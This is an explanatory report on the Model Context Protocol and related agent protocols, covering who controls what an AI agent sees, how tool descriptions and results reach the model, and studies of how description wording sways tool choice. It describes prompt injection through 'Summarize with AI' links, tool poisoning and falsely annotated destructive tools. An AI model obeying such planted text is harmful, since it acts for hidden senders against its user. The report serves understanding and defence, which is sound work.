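# Agent-to-Service Protocols and Who Controls What an AI Agent Is Shown

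## Agents, services and the Model Context Protocol

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task for a user by calling outside software, reading the results and deciding the next step. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which can only write about tomorrow's meeting, an agent can prepare for it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives an example in which ChatGPT answers a single request by checking the user's calendar, finding recent Slack messages and related emails, and reading documents in Google Drive. Developers call each function a model can use this way a tool.

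*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass, the model receives text and produces either an answer for the user or a request to call a tool. If it requests a call, the application around the model makes the call, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces an answer.

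Some agent tools only fetch information, while action tools do things such as send an email, edit a file or move money. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute and estimated that action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The estimate is based on download counts, which do not show whether any agent called the tool. About 90% of the downloads were for software work, so shopping, email and banking were still a small part of what Stein could observe.

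### Why the context matters

A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) lists what this usually includes: standing instructions, examples, definitions of the available tools, retrieved documents, stored memories, earlier turns of the conversation and whatever the tools have returned. An agent's context keeps changing because software reassembles and compresses it as the agent works. The model has general knowledge from its training, but everything it has about the current user and task is in the context.

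That gives anyone who can write into the context some influence over what the agent does. People rarely spell out a task completely. They ask an agent to pay the bill or answer the message without saying which one, and *ARGUS* (2026), a paper on defending agents against planted instructions, traces the weakness to these missing details. The agent has to fill them in from what it reads along the way, and some of that text may come from people who want to steer its choices. The model also receives all the text as one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). Labels can mark which part came from the user and which from a shop, but the model gives the user's words more weight only because it was trained to, and no hard barrier enforces this.

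An agent always works from a selection of the available text, so it matters who makes that selection, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the agent. Current language models relate every token in the context to every other, so *n* tokens produce *n*² pairs, and Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the context grows, which engineers call "context rot". Long tasks also produce more text than the context can hold.

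### One protocol instead of many connectors

Before an agent can read a mailbox, a developer has to connect the agent's application to the mailbox. Until late 2024 this generally meant writing separate software for each pairing of application and service, so ten applications and a hundred services could need a thousand connectors. If they all follow one standard, each application and each service needs only one implementation, for a total of 110.

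The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, proposed the idea to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026). Anthropic published it as open source on November 25 of that year. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) announced ready-made connections to Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems, and named the payments company Block among the first adopters.

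*The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (Olvera, 2025) describes MCP as originally meant only to let Claude's desktop application reach local files and simple tools. By the time MCP gained a proper way for a service to check whose account an agent was using, OpenAI had adopted the protocol and Microsoft was building it into Windows. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new body under the Linux Foundation with founding contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, so no single AI company now owns it.

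Downloads of the main MCP development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build for the protocol, have grown steeply since then. When the maintainers released a new version of MCP on July 28, 2026, the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) put downloads at close to half a billion a month. On the same day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gave a more cautious figure of above 400 million, which it called a fourfold rise within the year. By late November, Soria Parra and Delimarsky counted more than 700 million in 30 days, up from about 90 million a year earlier.

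Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a library, since automated systems download it again every time they rebuild a program. Two other figures come closer to measuring actual use. In July, Anthropic listed connections to over 950 services in Claude's directory and said that millions of people used them daily. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that calls from ChatGPT users through MCP in August were 98 times their January level. It did not publish the January number, so the figure shows growth but not the total number of calls.

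### Host, client and server

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software. The host is the application, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that runs the agent and assembles its context. The server is the program through which a service offers its tools and data. The client is a component inside the host that connects it to a server. The host creates one client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server.

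The Model Context Protocol deliberately gives the host more information and control than the servers. Under the design principles in its *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. The host keeps the full history, combines what the servers send, controls their permissions and handles the user's consent. A hotel's server might learn that somebody wants a room for two nights in May without learning that the same person also asked three competitors or complained to the agent about money.

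The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before exposing user data to a server or invoking a tool. It also advises treating a server's description of its own tools as untrusted unless the server is trustworthy. It adds that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles. Whether a user is clearly asked before the agent acts therefore depends on the company that built the host.

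A service and its server can also have different developers. Stein found an unofficial server for Google Calendar on the code-sharing site GitHub on December 5, 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar tools into their own products. Stein also detected AI assistance in 62% of the new servers of February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. The description of a service that an agent reads may therefore have been written by a third party or by another agent.

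Other protocols cover what MCP leaves out. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, carries tasks and messages between agents built by different companies. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets an agent place and pay for an order with a merchant. The Ad Context Protocol connects advertisers' agents with those of companies selling advertising space. It runs on top of MCP, so changes to MCP also affect advertising firms. PPC Land (2026) reported that MCP's July release forced these firms to rebuild their servers.

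### Who can affect what the agent sees

Six parties have a hand in the context, and they want different things from it.

| Party | How it affects the context | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| User | Writes the request and chooses which services to connect | A good result at a fair price, without giving away more than the task needs |
| Host company | Writes standing instructions, selects tools and results, shortens the history | Returning users, income, low computing costs |
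| Model developer | Trains the model, and so shapes how much weight it gives to text from each sender | A model that customers trust and pay for |
| Service | Writes tool descriptions and results | Sales, a direct relationship with the customer, data about demand |
| Authors of content the service carries | Write the emails, reviews, listings and documents that the service passes along | Anything from a reply to a theft |
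| Advertiser | Pays a host or a service for a place in front of the user | Attention at the moment of choice |

These interests often agree. For example, a hotel and its guest both want the agent to know when check-in closes. The content authors are the least predictable of the six, because neither the user nor the service selects them. Anyone who knows an email address can send a message that the owner's agent will read, and even an honest mail service will deliver it.

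One company can also appear in several rows. OpenAI develops models, runs ChatGPT as a host and sells advertising in it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put those advertising sales at an annual rate of $1 billion and described advertising as one pillar of the business, alongside subscriptions, products for companies and charges to developers. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertising service had reached 89 countries. More than 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

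Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets the user's intent over several turns of conversation to help select ads, and an auction helps determine which sponsored placement appears. An ad next to an answer need not change the answer, but the host now has both users and advertisers as paying customers, and they may prefer different answers to a question such as which running shoe to buy.

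### Injection and stripping

All these parties act on the agent's context by adding text or removing it. Context injection means adding text that the user did not ask for, and most of it is routine engineering. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on building personal agents, distinguishes files that the application loads at the start of a session from text that its code assembles while the agent runs. Users typically cannot see this assembled text. An agent with too little injected text has to reconstruct the background of a task at every step, and one with too much loses track of the task among irrelevant material.

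Services can also do this helpfully. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) introduced a way for a server to send "skills", written guidance for longer jobs, alongside its tools. Shopify, which runs online stores for merchants, uses it to help Claude design and update a store. The merchant didn't ask for the guidance, but it helps Claude deliver the better store they did ask for, and Claude loads it only when a job needs it.

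In one harmful case, found in ordinary email traffic, companies hid prompts behind links and buttons with labels such as "Summarize with AI". Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies over 60 days. Clicking opened the user's own assistant with a request already filled in, which asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stored that instruction, it could affect later conversations. All 31 companies were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Microsoft counted attempts, whose success varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported.

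These prompts came in web links, but a server could put the same sentence in a tool result. That would be prompt injection, the hostile kind of context injection, in which planted text gives the model instructions that did not come from its user.

Harmless and hostile instructions can have the same wording. A customer can reasonably type "Remember this shop as my preferred supplier", but it would be dishonest for the shop to type it on the customer's behalf. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) explains the difference using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. On this theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting, which depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. Shopify's guidance fits those norms because the merchant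 connected the service and wanted the job done. If the same guidance also steered Claude towards Shopify's paid extras, the sender, receiver and channel would be unchanged, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the guidance was still proper.

Stripping means removing part of what a service sent before the model or the user sees it. In the mildest form, the host can delete the raw text of a tool result from the history once the agent has used it and moved on, so that the model no longer receives it on later passes. Anthropic counts this among the safest ways to save space, and there is little reason to object, since few tasks need the full text of a search from forty steps ago.

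Summaries remove more information. When a conversation in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, nears the context limit, the application has the model summarise the history, then continues with the summary and the five most recently opened files. Some systems also use subagents, which may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. Anthropic's engineers warn that aggressive summarising can lose details that turn out to matter later. Suppose an agent reads early on that a hotel charges for cancellations, but the host's summary keeps only the room price. The agent then books the room for a traveller who had said the trip might be cancelled. The hotel disclosed the charge, but it cannot find out that the summary omitted it, because it cannot see the host's conversation.

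## How a service's text reaches the model

Suppose a user has connected an agent to two travel services, Tejo Stays and Alfama Rooms (both invented), and asks it for a hotel in Lisbon for two nights in May, under €150 a night. The host first requests a list of tools from each service's server. The model reads the lists, picks a tool and fills in a request, and the server returns some hotels. The services' text enters the model's context when the host loads the tool lists and again when the results arrive, and the host can change or drop that text at either point.

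### Listing the tools

To get a list, the host's client sends the server a `tools/list` request. Tejo Stays might answer as follows, in a shortened version of the format that the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out for the July 2026 release:

```json
{
  "tools": [{
    "name": "search_hotels",
    "title": "Hotel search",
    "description": "Search hotels by city, dates and price. Prices include tourist tax.",
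    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "city": { "type": "string" },
        "checkIn": { "type": "string", "description": "YYYY-MM-DD" },
        "nights": { "type": "integer" },
        "maxPrice": { "type": "number", "description": "Euros per night" }
      },
      "required": ["city", "checkIn", "nights"]
    },
    "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
  }]
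}
```

The service uses a tool's description to tell the model what the tool does and when to use it. The input schema lists the values the model can supply, their types and which ones are required. Each value can have its own description, so the service can write prose for the model in several places within a single tool.

Other parts of the definition are for people. The host can display the title, and an icon if the server supplies one. The Model Context Protocol also defines the description as human-readable, but its stated purpose is to act like a "hint" that improves the model's understanding. A user may see only "Hotel search" while the model reads a paragraph about the same tool. That paragraph can affect which of the two services the model picks. A hostile server can also hide instructions in it, an attack called tool poisoning.

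A server can also describe itself as a whole in a field called `instructions`. The host receives this text if it sends an optional `server/discover` request, and can add it to the standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation. Tejo Stays might write "Check availability before quoting a price", which could then appear alongside the host company's own rules for the model.

Tejo Stays and Alfama Rooms may both call their tool `search_hotels`, because tool names only have to be unique within a server. The Model Context Protocol advises hosts to tell such tools apart, for instance by adding a server identifier before the name. It warns against relying on the name a server gives itself for this, since two servers can choose the same one. The host might therefore show the model `tejo_search_hotels`, a name that neither service wrote.

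### Calling a tool

MCP leaves the choice of tool to the model, which can call one on its own initiative if the user's request seems to need it. (Servers can also offer files and other data, called resources, and there the host application decides what to use.) If the model chooses Tejo Stays, the client sends this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_hotels",
    "arguments": {
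      "city": "Lisbon", "checkIn": "2027-05-14",
      "nights": 2, "maxPrice": 150
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "ExampleHost", "version": "1.0.0"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The server receives the arguments and the name of the client software, but not the user's sentence. If the user also asked for somewhere quiet and the schema has no field for that, Tejo Stays won't receive that part of the request. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show the user the arguments before sending them, so that the user can catch any private data.

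When a server needs information the model has not supplied, it can return a result of type `input_required`, with a message for the user and a small form. Tejo Stays, for example, might ask for the ages of any children. The user can fill in the form, decline it or dismiss it. If the user fills it in, the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. The question and answer can pass between the service and the user without the model reading either. For passwords and other sensitive data, the server instead sends a web address where the user can enter the information.

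Supabase, a database company, plans to use these requests for confirmations. Its head of product told the Model Context Protocol Blog that the company's tools could ask the user before creating a project that costs money or running a query that deletes data. These confirmations come from the service, so they work only against honest mistakes, since a dishonest service would leave them out.

### Plain and structured results

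The answer from Tejo Stays might look like this:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Two hotels under €150: Casa Graça, €128; Hotel Rossio Sul, €141."
  }],
  "structuredContent": { "hotels": [
    { "name": "Casa Graça", "price": 128, "cancellationFee": 128 },
    { "name": "Hotel Rossio Sul", "price": 141, "cancellationFee": 0 }
  ]},
  "_meta": { "com.example/searchId": "s_481" }
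}
```

The result has three fields for information. `content` holds text, images or audio. `structuredContent` holds data in a fixed form that a program can process without interpreting prose. `_meta` holds technical details such as identifiers. In this example, only `structuredContent` contains the cancellation fee, so the agent's advice depends on whether its host passes that field to the model.

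Hosts differ in which parts of a service's response they forward to the model. *Structured Content vs Content*, a survey updated in June 2026, checked the source code of 18 open-source projects. It counted 19 clients, because Microsoft's Agent Framework behaves differently in Python and .NET. Ten clients forwarded only `content`, so their models would recommend Casa Graça without any information about the fee. Four, including OpenAI's programming agent Codex and Microsoft's editor VS Code, forwarded the structured data and dropped the text. The other five forwarded both when both were present. The survey could not cover closed products, including the ChatGPT and Claude apps that most people use.

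Most servers send only text, so the mismatch is rarer in practice than one would expect from these counts. A companion survey with the same title, *Structured Content vs Content*, examined 22 popular open-source servers. Eighteen sent only text and three sent both forms. The remaining server, from Supabase, declared a structured format in its code, but one of the company's libraries removed the declaration before sending and the data went out as text. The choice between fields could therefore matter for only three of the 22.

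Even plain text can lose information on either the service's side or the agent's. The server for Tavily, a search service, receives relevance scores from the company's system but drops them when it turns the results into prose. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agents, forwarded only the first block of text in a result. If Tejo Stays put its cancellation terms in a second block, a CrewAI agent would not receive them.

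A service that wants to avoid this must choose between two pieces of official advice. The core specification recommends that a server repeat its structured data as text, so that older clients receive everything. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Patterns*, a guide for services that draw their own interfaces, instead recommends a one-line text summary to keep bulky data out of the context. Under the guide's rules, the model gets the structured data only if `content` is empty. An earlier Model Context Protocol draft kept the structured data from the model altogether. The shorter text saves money and space, but the service must decide in advance which facts the model will need.

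Errors reach the model in the same way. If the agent asks for a date in the past, the server should report the problem inside an ordinary result, where the model can read it and try again. The error message is also text from the service, and it usually suggests what to do next.

### Interfaces drawn by the server

Tejo Stays could also show the user a map of Lisbon with a photo and a "Book" button for each hotel. MCP Apps, an optional extension to the protocol, lets a server supply a small web page for the host to display inside the conversation. The proposal for the extension came out in November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic wrote it with the creators of MCP-UI, an earlier project with the same aim.

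According to the Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview*, the server declares the page when it lists its tools, so the host can inspect the page before anyone uses it. When the model calls the tool, the host opens the page in a sandboxed frame, which cannot read the host's own page, cookies or storage. The frame can connect only to internet addresses the server has declared. The host then gives the page the call's arguments and result. OpenAI's *Reference* for developers specifies that in ChatGPT the page receives all three result fields, including the ones the model may not get.

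The page can also call the server's tools, including tools that the server hides from the model, such as one that changes the number of guests. It can ask the host to add text to the model's context. In one example in *MCP Apps Patterns*, the page adds text stating that the user is viewing a shopping cart and listing the items and the total. The model cannot check this because it cannot see the screen. The page can also post a message to the conversation, and the guide's sample message has the role "user". The user will normally have clicked something first, but the service's developer wrote the message.

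A service's text passes through the host, and the service cannot always tell whether it reached the model. In *MCP App updateModelContext silently dropped for live-rendered iframes (works after page refresh)*, a developer on OpenAI's forum described an app that sent an update to ChatGPT and received confirmation, but the update never reached the model. This is a single bug report, but it illustrates that a success message from the host shows only that the host received the text.

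### The audience label

A server can label each piece of content with an `audience`, which can be "user", "assistant" (the model) or both. Tejo Stays might mark its hotel photos for the user and a list of room codes for the model. A second label, `priority`, ranges from 0 (optional) to 1 (effectively required).

The Model Context Protocol defines both labels as hints. Hosts can use them to filter what they display or to choose what goes into the context, but they don't have to. A service therefore can't rely on the labels to keep anything secret from the user or the model, or to ensure that a safety notice marked for the user appears on the screen.

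There are good reasons to show the user and the model different things. Photos take up space in the model's context, and most travellers have no use for room codes. The guidance for MCP Apps tells developers to write `content` "for the model, not the user". Its sample text tells the model that an interactive chart is on the screen and not to describe the contents, which prevents the agent from repeating what the user can already see.

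The same separation makes errors harder to catch. For example, the map from Tejo Stays might show Casa Graça first, with its cancellation fee behind a small link, while the model receives only "The user can see two hotels on a map; do not list them." If the user asks which hotel is better for a trip that might fall through, the model has no data on fees, and the user assumes it has the same map. The model could call another tool to look up the fees, but it would first have to detect that information was missing.

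A service can also mark text for the model alone. If that text read "Recommend Casa Graça to travellers who want character", the user would see the recommendation but not its origin. Whether this is useful guidance or covert advertising depends on facts that the label does not record, such as whether Casa Graça paid for the sentence. The proposal for MCP Apps reflects some concern about this. According to the Model Context Protocol, the first version left out ordinary external web pages partly because of doubts about what the model could see of them and how anyone would review them.

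The table lists the fields. The last column covers text that its author has already sent or tried to send, since a server can leave out most things before sending.

| Field | Who writes it | Does the model see it? | Does the user see it? | Who can drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server instructions | Server | If the host includes them | If the host displays them | Host |
| Tool name and description | Server | Normally, though the host may change the name | If the host displays them | Host |
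| Tool title and icon | Server | No need to | Normally | Host |
| Input schema | Server | Normally | If the host displays it | Host |
| Tool annotations | Server | No need to; they inform the host | Indirectly, through warnings and confirmations | Host |
| Call arguments | Model | Yes | The host should show them first | Host, or the user by refusing the call |
| `content` | Server | Usually | If the host displays it | Host |
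| `structuredContent` | Server | Depends on the host | Through the server's interface, if it has one | Host |
| `_meta` in a result | Server | Not intended | Only if the interface displays it | Host |
| Request for user input | Server | Not necessarily | Yes | Host; the user can also decline |
| Server-drawn interface | Server | Not necessarily | Yes | Host |
| Context update from that interface | Server's page | If the host passes it on | Not necessarily | Host |
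| Client identity | Host | No need to | No need to | Host |

The host appears in every row of the last column. The user appears in two, and then only if the host asks.

### Tool annotations

The line `"readOnlyHint": true` in the tool list is a tool annotation, a short statement by the server about how its tool behaves. Annotations came into MCP with the release of March 26, 2025. Besides a display title, there are four, and each has a default that applies if the server leaves it out:

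| Annotation | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Could it delete or overwrite something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is a repeated call harmless? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes |

Annotations default to the worst case, so a server benefits from filling them in. A host might run a read-only search immediately but ask for confirmation before running a tool that deletes files. But the server writes its own annotations, so a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files when the agent calls it. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

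Some of the Model Context Protocol's developers doubted that tool annotations would be useful if clients couldn't trust them. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), a post on the protocol's blog, recounts the original discussion. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's two creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it, but wondered what a client should do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the tool's title. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

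Hungerford and colleagues defend the compromise by arguing that hints can be useful without being guarantees. A company that runs its own servers knows who wrote the annotations and can base rules on them. A wrong title from a stranger's server does little harm. For anything that must not happen, they recommend sandboxes and network controls, which work even if a server's annotations are false. Their argument is sound for companies with security staff, but it helps ordinary users less because, as they acknowledge, most clients treat all installed servers as equally trusted.

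Many servers omit annotations, and as of the March 2026 post, no MCP client displayed them in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The nearest equivalent was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had switched on. In the OpenAI forum thread *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, developers complained that ChatGPT labelled their read-only tools as "write" and asked for permission each time. However, a host that ignores annotations from servers it doesn't know is following Hosmer's advice.

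The four hints also don't directly indicate whether a tool spends money. Suppose Tejo Stays has a second tool, `book_hotel`. A booking creates a reservation and deletes nothing, so an honest developer could set `destructiveHint` to false. A host that warned users only about destructive tools would let the agent spend €256 on Casa Graça without a warning. A host can avoid this by asking the user before running any tool that isn't marked read-only, but the user would see many more prompts.

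No annotation on a single tool can describe the danger of combining tools. Hungerford and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which holds that an agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information out. A tool that searches email may be harmless until the user connects a second server that can post to the web. In March, five proposals for further annotations were open, including one from GitHub and OpenAI for marking trust and sensitivity. An interest group with members from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Cloudflare and others was forming to assess them. According to the Model Context Protocol project, the group's scope includes whether to put annotations on results as well as on tools.

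### Consent without enforcement

Under the Model Context Protocol, hosts must get the user's consent before they share user data, invoke a tool, or send resource data elsewhere. Users must also understand what they are agreeing to and keep control over what the host shares and what the agent does. In the Lisbon example, the user should be able to see and refuse the search as well as the booking.

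MCP cannot enforce any of this, as its specification states. The protocol covers only the messages between client and server, and Tejo Stays receives the same valid `tools/call` whether the user read a clear question and clicked "Allow", approved all calls months ago or never saw a prompt. No field in the message could prove which happened, because the host would fill in that field.

The wording is also weaker than it first appears. The specification follows an internet convention in which MUST marks a strict requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers can depart from for good reason. These meanings apply only to words in capitals, and the consent principles use "must" in lower case. The detailed rules for tools use SHOULD, so they only recommend that there always be a person who can refuse a call, and that applications make clear which tools the model has and when it uses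 them. The rule against trusting annotations from unknown servers, however, uses MUST.

The softer wording has practical advantages. Hungerford and colleagues report that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer to sandbox the agent. An agent that compares forty hotels would be useless if it asked for confirmation forty times, and people who face constant prompts tend to click through them. But the softer wording also lets a host comply with every strict rule in the specification while rarely asking its users to confirm anything.

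### What changed in July 2026

Before the July release, a client and server identified themselves to each other in an opening handshake and could then use a session to link later messages. The new version removes both the handshake and sessions. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, including the protocol version and the features the client supports. Each request should also include the client's name and version, unless someone has configured the client not to send them.

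Tejo Stays can therefore log which application sent each search without tracking a session. The client supplies the name and the protocol does not verify it, so any program can call itself Claude. The name is intended for display, logging and debugging, and the Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that servers not change their behaviour because of it. A service could still use the name in each message to quote one price to ChatGPT users and another to everyone else.

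Another change is that the tool list must no longer vary from one connection to another or as a side effect of an earlier request. A server that follows this rule can't respond to an agent's search for Lisbon with new tool descriptions written for that customer. The list may still change over time and vary with the user's permissions, so Tejo Stays can offer a loyalty-scheme tool only to members.

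Servers can also ask less of the host than before. They could previously send the client requests over a connection that stayed open, but now they can ask the user for input only in reply to something the client has sent. The maintainers have deprecated "sampling", which let a server ask the host's model to write text for it. A sampling request could ask for context from every connected server, which might have brought Alfama Rooms' prices into a job for Tejo Stays. Hosts could refuse, and the maintainers had already discouraged requests for this context in the November 2025 version. Sampling will keep working until at least July 2027.

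The name of the tool now travels in the header of each web request, so the gateways and security systems between host and server can read it without opening the message. A server can also have the client copy chosen arguments into the header. If Tejo Stays chooses the `city` argument, a company's network equipment can record that an employee's agent searched for hotels in Lisbon. The Model Context Protocol warns developers not to choose arguments that contain passwords or personal data.

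A server that needs to remember a shopping cart or a reserved room now gives the model a reference, such as `hold_7f3a`, which the model has to include in its next call. The old sessions could hide this information from the model. According to the Model Context Protocol Blog, the visible reference works better than hidden session data because the model can pass it from one tool to another. But the reference is also part of the context, so if the host shortens the history and the summary omits `hold_7f3a`, the agent can no longer confirm the room, and to Tejo Stays it looks as if the customer lost interest.

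## How tool descriptions influence which service an agent picks

Either Tejo Stays or Alfama Rooms could run the Lisbon search, so unless the user names one, the model decides which one gets the chance of a booking. It chooses based on text the two competitors wrote themselves, and it cannot inspect the code behind their tools, as *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) explains.

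### How the model chooses

If the user has connected only a few services, the host can put every tool definition in the context. With hundreds of tools, it needs a shortlist. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a search program scores each tool's text against the request and passes only the highest-scoring tools to the model, which picks one. If a tool's description scores badly, the model never sees the tool, however good it is.

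The model writes the name of a tool in the same way as any other text, by giving each possible continuation a probability. A simple formula shows how wording can affect the result. Give each tool *i* a score *s*ᵢ for how strongly its text attracts the model, and suppose that the model picks tool *i* with probability

exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where exp(*s*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *s*, and the sum runs over all the tools on offer. If Tejo Stays and Alfama Rooms have equal scores, the split is 50/50. If Tejo Stays adds wording that raises its score by 1, it gets 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 73% of the searches, and Alfama Rooms gets 27%. Wording that adds 2 makes the split 88/12. If Alfama Rooms then adds the same wording, both scores rise equally and the split returns to 50/50. Only the amount of text has grown.

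This is an illustration, not a measured law. Nobody can look up a tool's score, and real models depart from the formula in ways the experiments below show.

### Praise

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, took 258 requests from a standard test of tool calling, each with one suitable tool. They added a copy of the tool with an edited description and ran each request twice, switching the order in which the two tools were listed. One edit added a claim that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and an instruction to call it whenever possible. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78% of cases and the original in 11%. With a longer edit, which added a usage example and claims about maintenance and popularity, the figures were 76% and 6%. GPT-4.1 still completed about 80% of the requests, so a developer who tracked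 only the success rate would have missed the shift.

The effect appeared across the ten models that Faghih and colleagues tested. It was largest in OpenAI's o4-mini, which used tools with the short edit over 17 times as often as competing tools, even though it reasons before answering.

The short edit mixes praise with an instruction, but Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested praise alone on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Each trial offered two tools for the same job, and one description might begin "A world-class weather forecast tool". A script checked that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about what the tool could do. Wang set the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

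Combining four kinds of praise (superlatives, popularity, expert approval and promises of happy users) raised a tool's share from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. This is equivalent to adding about 3.1 and 2.3 to the score in the formula. On applications that Wang had held back for a final check, the gains fell to 35 and 31 points, and no single kind of praise had a statistically reliable effect. The results are provisional until independent raters finish checking the phrases for hidden factual claims. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped a tool about as much as one superlative did.

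Praise in a tool's description sometimes led the models to pick a tool that could not do the job. Neither model ever picked a tool that lacked the right region or language, with or without praise. But when the weaker tool's limit was a number, praise raised how often nano picked it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini did from 0% to 21%. For a task with a 300 MB file, nano picked a tool with a 5 MB limit over a plainly described one with a 2 GB limit in 80% of trials when the weaker tool was praised, and in half of trials when it was not. If this pattern holds, a service that covers only Spain would not get picked for a Lisbon search by praising itself, but a service that accepts groups of up to ten might get picked for a booking for 40 people.

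Some companies already write descriptions like this. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two tools that fetch up-to-date documentation for programmers, one from Exa and one from Context7. In its description, Exa promises the "highest quality" and "freshest context" and urges the model to use the tool for any task involving code. The model may then call Exa's tool even if the user has asked for Context7. Ye and colleagues class the whole description as tool poisoning. That seems right for the instruction about code, which is close to a hostile instruction when it overrides the user, but "highest quality" is ordinary advertising.

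### Useful information

Services can also win more calls by describing their tools accurately and fully. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten groups of five real MCP servers that did equivalent jobs. In each group, they rewrote one server's description to correct errors, explain when to use the tool and document its inputs and results. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini picked the improved server for 72% of 1,000 requests, compared with the 20% expected from an even split.

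This kind of competition can help the user. The same study of 10,831 servers found 3,449 that misstated what an input means. If all five servers in a group corrected their descriptions, each would again get about 20% of the calls, but the agent should make fewer mistakes.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, also found that relevance mattered. They tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools, using requests that any tool in the group could handle. The best predictor of a tool's share of selections was how closely its description matched the request in meaning, while the number of promotional words had little relation to that share. This appears to contradict Wang, but Wang changed only the praise, whereas *BiasBusters* compared 50 existing tools that differed in many ways at once, which makes the effect of praise hard to isolate. The features they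 measured also explained less than 40% of the variation in the tools' shares.

The names of a tool's input fields can decide whether a model picks it. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five models in August and September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with extended reasoning off or at a minimum. They changed one part of a tool's definition at a time and analysed the choices with a formula of the same form as the one above, plus a term for the tool's place in the list. The input schema had the largest and most consistent effect, although its main purpose is to tell the model how to call the tool. Descriptions that explained the inputs also helped, while tool names rarely mattered.

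Renaming an email tool's `to` field `recipient_id` cut the tool's share of agents' picks to between 1% and 10% when the alternative was an otherwise identical tool. Renaming the field `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. The likely reason is that `recipient_id` suggests an account number, which the user had not supplied, so avoiding the tool would be sensible. The drop disappeared when both fields had the same written explanation.

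The user's request can also determine which tool an agent picks. When the user asked to send a copy to a second person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. So the traveller who wants somewhere quiet may do better to say so, provided one of the services has a field for it.

### Position and brand

Models also favour some tools for reasons unrelated to their descriptions. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools, and it used the first correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%. In Wang's main experiment, the first of two identical tools had a lead of about 72 points with both models. Earlier, exploratory runs by Wang compared the effects of sales language and position in five models:

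| Model | Picks of the sales-heavy description over a neutral one | Picks of the first of two neutral tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 81% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | 21% |

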